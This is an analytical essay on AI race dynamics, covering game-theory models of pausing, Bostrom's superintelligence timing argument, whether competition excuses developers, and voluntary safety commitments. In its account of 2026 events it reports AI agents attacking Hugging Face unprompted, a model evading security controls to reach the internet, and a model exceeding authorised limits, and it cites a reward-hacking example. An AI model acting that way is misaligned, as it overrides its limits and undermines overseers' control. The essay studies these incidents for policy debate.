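They also identify a fourth situation, in which the leading state is frightened enough to pause but the one behind keeps racing because it sees its only chance to overtake. The prisoner's dilemma is most likely when the two states are level. Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence consists largely of open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the views of researchers and voters more than those of the governments that would have to agree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for a national race faces severe challenges even if one accepts key parts of its supporters' worldview.

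In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add time to the analysis. In their model, two firms improve their technology until they decide to stop, and each advance by the leader risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If another month's work would raise a firm's future profits by 3 per cent, with a 1 per cent risk of destroying them, the firm continues. Once the gain is 1 per cent and the risk 3 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

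If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both will stop by about that point. They may race until disaster is certain if the news travels too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Faster news can backfire for a time, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that knowledge is dangerous, which concerned knowledge that a rival is close behind. That knowledge makes a firm hurry, whereas knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop as well.

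In this model, even a firm with no rival keeps going until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain, and it ignores the lives of people outside the firm. Two firms could therefore reach a perfect agreement and still expose everyone else to far more risk than those people would accept. Such an agreement would end the race but could still be a shadow solution.

What AI companies say suggests a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would want to go on racing after the others had stopped. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing to persuade its rivals to stop, so actions are better evidence:

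- A company in a stag hunt should welcome inspections that could prove it had paused, and should stop once it had proof that its rivals had.
- A company in a prisoner's dilemma might praise a pause in public but resist inspection, or use a secure lead to pull further ahead.
- A company that thought winning would be a disaster, and that its own work added to the danger, should stop alone.

### A longer life for the living

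The economist Charles Jones, whose estimates of how much to spend on AI safety appeared earlier, has also studied how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In a 2024 model, which Bostrom summarises, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. The planner also accepts much more risk if the AI reduces deaths from other causes.

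An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 units today, and AI would make people so rich that it was worth 8. They would gain on average as long as the risk of extinction was below 25 per cent. If extra money soon stopped making them happier, a year might be worth only 6.5, and the limit would fall to about 8 per cent. But if AI also doubled the years they had left, the limit would rise to 54 per cent. People with so much to gain also have good reason to pay for a safer system first, so large benefits don't make safety less important.

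Bostrom takes this reasoning much further. He considers only the interests of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 97 per cent, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be greater than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

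This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In most of his results, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly, or if people discount the future or value their first extra century more than their tenth. In many cases he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers could learn most from studying the finished system.

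Waiting affects people very differently. Suppose launching an advanced AI today would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and another year of safety work would reduce that risk.

| Whose interests count | Chance of missing the benefits by waiting a year | Waiting is better if the risk falls below about |
|---|---|---|
| A seriously ill person | 10% | 11% |
| An average living person | 2.5% | 18% |
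| Humanity over the long term | 0.18% | 19.9% |

The last row overstates the danger of waiting because it uses Toby Ord's estimate of all existential risks, which includes AI. If a year's work would lower the risk from 20 to 19 per cent, the average living person would do better to launch now, although humanity would be more likely to survive if everyone waited.

Self-preservation usually gives living people a reason to protect future generations too. The hope that advanced AI will let them live much longer weakens that link, because anyone who dies before it is launched misses the whole benefit. Some people will therefore accept a greater risk of extinction to get it sooner. Living people's interests also conflict with one another, and Bostrom finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

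If the gamble succeeded, people who lived for centuries would have to live with the long-term results of their own later decisions, so they would have less opportunity to pass burdens on to others. This would not help the people who would never exist if the gamble failed.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, what people actually want, and whether they consent. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in order to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he had planned to analyse the long-term view too, but left it for later work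 that "might never get done".

His disclaimer answers the complaint about future generations as far as the calculation goes, but not the complaint about consent. A company is not entitled to gamble with people's lives, even if it is correct that the gamble would benefit them on average. A majority vote would be much better than letting a few companies decide, though the voters still could not consent on behalf of later generations.

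### How likely is the disaster?

The structure of the moral storm matters here only if the danger from AI is real. Many people who expect AI to seize control rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that predicting a catastrophe takes much more. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting extinction requires showing that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would permanently disempower humanity.

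Thorstad accepts that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goals. One program, rewarded for having no visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he thinks such mistakes are far from a desire for world domination. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

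Thorstad has found a gap in the argument, but his chatbot example is weak evidence that people are safe. A system can give the right moral answer in a conversation and still act differently when it works alone on a long task. His criticism also does not apply to the danger of misuse, since a person who wants to make a virus does not need an AI that seeks power.

Forecasts vary widely. Roussel and colleagues say that median estimates of the risk of extinction are often around 5 per cent. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave disasters of this magnitude at least a 10 per cent chance. Those surveys predate 2026 and do not establish the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use. Opinions in the current debate differ even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will almost certainly die, while Bostrom's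 examples use starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent.

Even if the estimate of the risk is low, the incentive problem remains, since a company would still keep the profits and share the danger with everyone else. But the estimate matters a great deal when deciding what to do, because a measure that is clearly worth its cost if the risk is 10 per cent may not be if it is 0.01 per cent.

Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. Warnings about extinction could still be true even if they have this effect. Some of these critics also suggest that such talk caused the rise in AI investment, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence of this and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

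### Delay can also harm the future

A pause would have drawbacks for people alive today, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might one day prevent many of those deaths. It could also harm later generations, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Work might move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making later progress sudden and more dangerous. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep it afterwards. People would also remain exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help to prevent.

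Several of these are objections to a badly designed pause. A pause that included military projects and limited the supply of computers would avoid some of them, but it would need stronger enforcement, which makes the worry about surveillance more serious. The point about other dangers applies to any pause, but at the rates in the table above it would justify accepting only a small additional risk from AI.

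Bostrom's most serious worry is that a temporary pause could become permanent. If superintelligence would let humanity achieve far more than it otherwise could, a permanent ban might itself be an existential catastrophe. People who banned it to protect themselves would then have passed an enormous loss on to their successors. But a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible, since later generations can lift it as long as humanity survives.

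## Does the race between AI developers excuse those who take part?

People who build a technology they think could kill everyone often say that others would build it anyway. The leading AI companies have used this race argument since their earliest days. It helps to judge each company by comparing what it said it could not do without its rivals to what it then did without them.

### What the companies said and did

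In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men helped to found OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race that left no time for safety, and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to success first. But it also said that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

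Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that they hoped to make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without them. They hoped other companies would copy Anthropic's safety methods and compete for staff and customers who cared about safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits there is a tension in this plan, because it works best for the leading company, but being ahead "also accelerates the field".

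In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July, according to Fortune (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the technology. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By one count, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3 per cent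 of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's. The signatories did not call for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out, and they promised nothing on behalf of their own companies.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He said that slowing the whole industry would take coordination between companies and then between governments.

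Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

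OpenAI did slow down after its own models misbehaved. In August, following the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because one of them had evaded security controls and reached the internet without permission. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

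On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

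The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

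Both companies have therefore done some of what the race argument suggests they could not do alone. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice, because a company whose models break out of its own systems has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, but it is hard to judge how much the company is giving up, since smaller research continues. If a company can delay a model whenever safety requires it, as Zuckerberg's reply implies, then Meta cannot blame its rivals when it fails to do so.

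### Justification, excuse and reduced blame

In the 1950s, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for an act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies being fully responsible for it.

Suppose a woman drives too fast through a village. If she is taking a dying child to hospital, she may be justified. If a passenger is holding a gun to her head, she has an excuse. If she is exhausted and afraid of losing her job for being late, she is still to blame, though less than someone who speeds for fun. In the first case she may keep speeding until she reaches the hospital, in the second she should slow down as soon as the gun is gone, and in the third she should slow down immediately.

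The race argument combines five claims, which would prove different things if they were sound.

| Claim | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| If we stopped, others would do the same work. | Justification: our work does no extra harm |
| Competition forces us to continue. | Excuse, or reduced blame |
| It is unfair or futile for one company to stop alone. | Justification: nobody has a duty to stop alone |
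| A careful company in front is the lesser evil. | Justification: joining is the right choice |
| Nobody can stop it. | Excuse: nobody is to blame for failing to do the impossible |

### Would someone else do the same work?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in a 1975 article, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice. Glover concluded that people should count a tiny harm as a share of the whole rather than treat it as zero.

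An engineer may say that one person's work is too small to matter, but a company usually claims that a rival would take its place. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, but it would be absurd to call both of them innocent. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he included only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For advanced AI, this group would include every company whose restraint was needed to avert the danger.

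The leading companies are also probably not so easy to replace. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Anthropic also claims to influence the whole industry by example, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its restraint would change nothing. Amodei could answer that rivals copy practices that attract good recruits but don't want to copy a delay that loses customers. This distinction is fair, but by making it he would concede that Anthropic makes a large difference in some ways, so the company would have to argue about the size of the difference.

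### Pressure from investors and from China

A company that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors, and so lose influence over how others build AI. Large sums are at stake. Roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November.

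English law accepts duress as an excuse for many crimes, but only if the person faced a threat of death or serious injury. Duress does not excuse murder, and it is not available to people who joined a criminal gang knowing that other members might pressure them. These limits weaken an AI company's claim that the race excuses it, because the company endangers other people's lives to avoid losing money. Its founders also knew what they were joining. OpenAI described the danger of a race in 2018, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was working on AI's risks by 2016.

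The events of 2026 suggest that investors leave the companies some freedom to slow down. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the article mentioned earlier. This evidence is thin, because a broker had recommended the shares that day and a longer pause might not affect the company's results until late 2027, but it does not suggest that investors are forcing the companies to race.

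Fear of China is a more serious reason. Amodei says the world must not allow authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, which is closer to self-defence than to duress. How much this excuses depends on the size of the lead. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that Anthropic puts its main Chinese rivals six to twelve months behind. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and a delay that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. He hopes to hold China back by restricting its supply of advanced chips.

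Fear of China might excuse refusing to halt AI development unilaterally for two years, but it is a poor excuse for refusing to halt for six weeks. It also gives American companies no reason to race each other, except to the extent that their rivalry keeps the country ahead.

Employees may have a better excuse than their employers because some need the salary and none controls the company, though most could find other work. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Rotblat had similarly left the Manhattan Project in 1944, once the original reason for it no longer applied.

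### Slowing down alone

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of people who refuse to restrain themselves when others do not. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that anyone who kept promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". Modern philosophers discuss such cases as partial compliance, where some people do their duty and others do not.

Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that nobody has to take on extra work because others shirk. Suppose ten rich people could prevent a famine by giving £100 each, but five refuse. Murphy thinks the other five still owe only £100 each, even though £200 each would save everyone. His critics find this too lenient, since the starving need just as much help when some people refuse to give.

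Even if Murphy is right, his principle is about the duty to help people, whereas an AI developer is helping to create the danger. If ten drivers are racing through a village, it may be unfair that the one who slows down loses the prize. That driver can complain about the other nine, but the unfairness doesn't justify endangering the villagers.

The claim that restraint would be futile is a stronger excuse. If one company stops and a more reckless one takes its place, the danger may grow. But even on Hobbes's own view, the company still has a duty to seek peace wherever it has some hope of getting it. He wrote that anyone who has enough assurance that others will keep the rules, and breaks them anyway, "seeketh not peace, but war".

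A company that thinks stopping alone would be useless can therefore publish its terms for stopping: which rivals would have to join, for how long, and who would inspect them. It would give up very little unless the others accepted. A company that says it wants a joint halt but won't spell out its terms gives people a reason to doubt it.

Competition law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be forming a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

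Lawfare explains, however, that a company that decides on its own to pause raises little legal concern, since the main American rule applies to agreements. The legal risk of a joint pause depends on its design. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer should stop work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

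A company could therefore cite the law as a reason not to sign an agreement, but not as a reason for failing to ask politicians to change the law. The lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety have already urged the companies to work together to remove the danger created by "their rush to build", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). State lawmakers cannot promise that federal officials will not act against the companies, but their letter makes it harder to claim that nobody wants an agreement.

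### The careful developer

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published a story about an imaginary chemist, George, who has a family to support and cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research much more enthusiastically. Williams used the story to object to theories that judge acts only by their results. Under such a theory, George should take the job and work slowly, and Williams thought this made the decision look too easy.

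A careful AI company is in George's position, except that it intends to win. Suppose that if the company stays out, less careful rivals will build advanced AI with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it joins, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which would lower the risk to 10 per cent. If it loses, the risk stays at 15 per cent. The average risk if it joins is therefore 12.5 per cent, so joining appears to make the world safer by 2.5 percentage points.

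But another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. If the added haste raises the risk by 1 point, the total is 13.5 per cent and the company was right to join. If haste adds 4 points, the total is 16.5 per cent and the careful company has made matters worse. Joining lowers the overall risk only if haste adds less than 2.5 points.

This limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

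| Assumption | Risk before counting haste | Haste the company can afford |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| The company wins only one time in five | 14% | 1 point |
| The risk if it wins is really 13% | 14% | 1 point |
| Rivals copy its methods, so the risk if it loses is 12% | 11% | 4 points |

The last row represents Amodei's race to the top. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, a careful company can do good even if it loses the race. But this is his impression, and he has a large stake in the answer. He also admits that leading the field speeds it up, without saying by how much. The argument depends on whether the good influence on other companies outweighs the added speed, and nobody has measured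 either.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that a company behind the leader can still have some influence, but he thinks it has less. In the example, a company that never won but whose methods rivals copied just as fully would leave the risk at 12 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for one that won half the time. Trying to win would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 1 point of haste. If rivals paid less attention to a follower, the case for leading would be stronger.

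The third row, where the company is less safe than it thinks, deserves the most attention. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, several of his colleagues at OpenAI left to found a more careful company, and Musk also left OpenAI and later started xAI. These founders all saw the faults of the existing companies and added another competitor, but they can't all have been the safest. A company that believes it is safer than its rivals should let outsiders with no stake in the answer test that belief, just as any lesser-evil argument needs evidence that others can check.

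### "Nobody can stop it"

The strongest version of this claim is that the knowledge has already spread too far for any ban to work. Many countries have talented researchers, and governments want the military advantages. Trump's and China's reactions support it. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Trump's officials have argued that international rules would hobble the United States against China, though their position may be softening.

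However, developers who are said to be unable to stop are often just unwilling. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the July statement, wrote that the world is in a deadly race and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He was right to use the word "willing". His conclusion that the companies must coordinate to survive is a good reason to seek an agreement rather than give up on one.

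The claim that a slowdown is impossible can also be self-fulfilling, because if everyone believes it, nobody will work out how to check that rivals have slowed down. Amodei's account of 2023 illustrates this. He may well be right that researchers would have learned little from a pause then, but his reason did not apply to preparing for a later one. In July 2026, the signatories were asking the government to help begin work that could have started three years earlier.

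Even if advanced AI were certain to arrive, when it arrived and how safe it was would still depend on what people did. The fact that everyone dies eventually is no defence to murder. Amodei makes a similar point when he rejects comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. A company that believes this cannot treat the speed of the race as an exception, because it chooses how fast it moves.

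### Is the race itself the wrong?

The five claims treat the race as an external fact that each company has to deal with. On the opposite view, the race consists of what the companies do, and taking part is itself wrong. The Iowa Supreme Court took this view of a drag race in *State v. McFadden* (1982). One driver lost control and hit another car, and he and a six-year-old girl died. McFadden, his opponent, had not touched either car, but the court upheld his manslaughter conviction because he had helped to create the danger by racing, and the other driver's speeding would not have excused him.

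A second invented example shows how sound arguments can together lead to a wrong of this kind. Companies A and B each believe that their own work carries a 10 per cent risk and that the other's carries a 15 per cent risk. If neither joined the race, more patient researchers would build advanced AI later, at a 5 per cent risk.

If B joins and A stays out, A expects a 15 per cent risk. If A joins too, it expects a 14 per cent risk, including the 1.5 points that haste adds, so joining looks like the lesser evil. B can reason the same way about A. Each believes that it has lowered the risk by 1 point, yet together they have raised it from 5 per cent to 14. This is Parfit's point in a new form, because neither company can see what is wrong by looking only at the effects of its own decision.

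The comparison with drag racing is limited because McFadden and his opponent had agreed to race, whereas the AI companies never did, and some of the companies say they entered to make the contest safer. These differences matter for Christopher Kutz's theory in *Complicity* (2000), which holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result. His principle fits the employees of one company well, since they knowingly work together, but it fits rival companies less well because each would prefer the others to fail.

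The view that the wrong lies in the race itself is therefore most convincing when applied to those who make the race worse: companies that speed up without seeking an agreement, investors who reward only speed, and politicians who describe AI as a prize for the winner. It is less convincing when applied to a company that joins late, slows down where it can and works openly for limits that would bind it. Such a company may still be mistaken about its own effect, but unlike McFadden, it is trying to end the race.

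### Who benefits from calling it a race?

Gardiner suspected in 2006 that people favour the commons model of climate change because it suits them. He also objected that the model treats failure as something the parties inflict on themselves, so that their own interests should be enough to put it right. This hides the innocent people who suffer from decisions they had no part in.

The same suspicion applies to AI. When Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, the companies are the prisoners, and the tragedy seems to be that they all lose. But most of the people at risk own no shares, will never work for an AI company and have no decision to make in the race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classifies malicious use of AI as an intentional cause of risk and the AI race as an "environmental/structural" one. The distinction is useful for choosing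 remedies, since arrests can stop terrorists but cannot remove the incentives to race. However, it can also make the race sound like something that happens to companies rather than something they do.

The July statement shows how this selective attention might work. Its signatories described the pressure on every company quite accurately. They asked the government for help but didn't say what their own employers could do in the meantime. Within a few months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown that they could do something. Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, criticized the statement more harshly for its mild tone. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

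A more innocent explanation is that the signatories wanted a text that people with very different views could support. A convenient description can also be true. They were also asking for rules that would restrict their own work, which people looking for an excuse seldom do. But a slowdown might suit the companies too. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks it would help them because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Others accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep out its competitors.

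Applying standards unevenly would be better evidence of moral corruption. For example, a company might demand proof that its rivals will slow down but expect the public to trust its own good intentions. It might also cite competition whenever caution would be expensive but not when recruiting staff.

### What those who stay in the race still owe

A good reason for taking part in a wrong doesn't always remove responsibility for it. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin discuss the aid workers who helped Rwandan refugees in 1994. The leaders of the genocide controlled many of the camps and used the aid to strengthen their forces. Some organisations left, while others stayed because the refugees would have suffered without them. Lepora and Goodin think it can be right to stay, but that those who do are still contributing to a wrong and have to answer for it.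 They should keep their contribution as small as their purpose allows and keep looking for a way out.

This implies first that an AI company needs to justify each increase in speed separately. If it entered the race to overtake careless rivals, that reason weakens once it is ahead. A company that needs a three-month lead to carry out its safety plan has no such reason to seek a nine-month lead.

A developer should also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. A useful promise would name the evidence, such as a model hiding its reasoning from its developers in a certain proportion of tests. It would also let somebody outside the company decide whether that evidence had appeared, because the people inside have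 the most to lose from stopping.

Finally, those who say that only binding rules can stop the race should support rules that bind them. Amodei has published principles for legislation and says that federal law should set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. In October, however, a draft of a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's chief lobbyists promised to revise what the draft said about overriding state laws. OpenAI has called for shared standards, but according to UA.News it has not said what role the government should play or what should happen to a company that breaks those standards. Each company can correct these things whatever its rivals do.

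## Voluntary AI safety commitments: do they reduce the risk or only appear to?

AI companies have made many safety promises that nobody can enforce. Since 2023 they have made them to two American presidents and at an international summit in Seoul, and have written their own safety policies. These promises could be useful first steps, or they could be shadow solutions, which look like progress but leave the larger problem unsolved.

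The four questions raised by the Paris Agreement also apply to AI: whom a measure protects, whether it still binds when it becomes burdensome, who can check it, and whether it displaces stronger action. The first question changes slightly because an AI disaster could also kill people alive today. It matters more whether a promise protects the public or mainly protects the companies from lawsuits and embarrassment.

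### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous weaknesses, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a system. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments.

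Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

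Companies did best on promises that cost little to keep. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights, which is expensive and wins few customers, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared private information about risks with the government. Some high scores also meant little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, although half of the 16 made no systems that produce either.

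A company may score low only because it did not publish what it does. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of how they guard their model weights could help thieves. A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything, because a company might have done the same without them. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better. The indicators also count equally, so a company that satisfied 29 of the 30 would score 97 per cent even if it lacked the one safeguard that would have stopped a thief from stealing a dangerous model.

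### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the best-known signatories met the deadline. Several others missed it, and the British and South Korean governments, which had announced the commitments, had no power to punish them.

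Publishing a safety framework was easier than carrying out the commitments. In March 2025 Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks before it published a safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul, which Google denied. Google had called the early release experimental, and no independent body existed to decide whether that made a difference.

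Under most company frameworks, researchers test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further. One advantage is that the company decides what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished product to sell. But the same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules.

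Companies have changed their voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause pledge in 2026, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and still be more careful than the rival. But if every company had a clause like this, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards at once, when the race was most dangerous.

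The companies have sometimes made real sacrifices, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model. But nobody outside the companies could have required either decision, and nobody can stop them from reversing it.

### What outside graders can see

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, regularly grades the leading companies. For the July 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public material and a questionnaire, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) fall into six categories:

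| Category | Best grade | Middle grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | D | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | D− | 4 |
| Current harms | B− | C− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | D | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D− | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | 6 |

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

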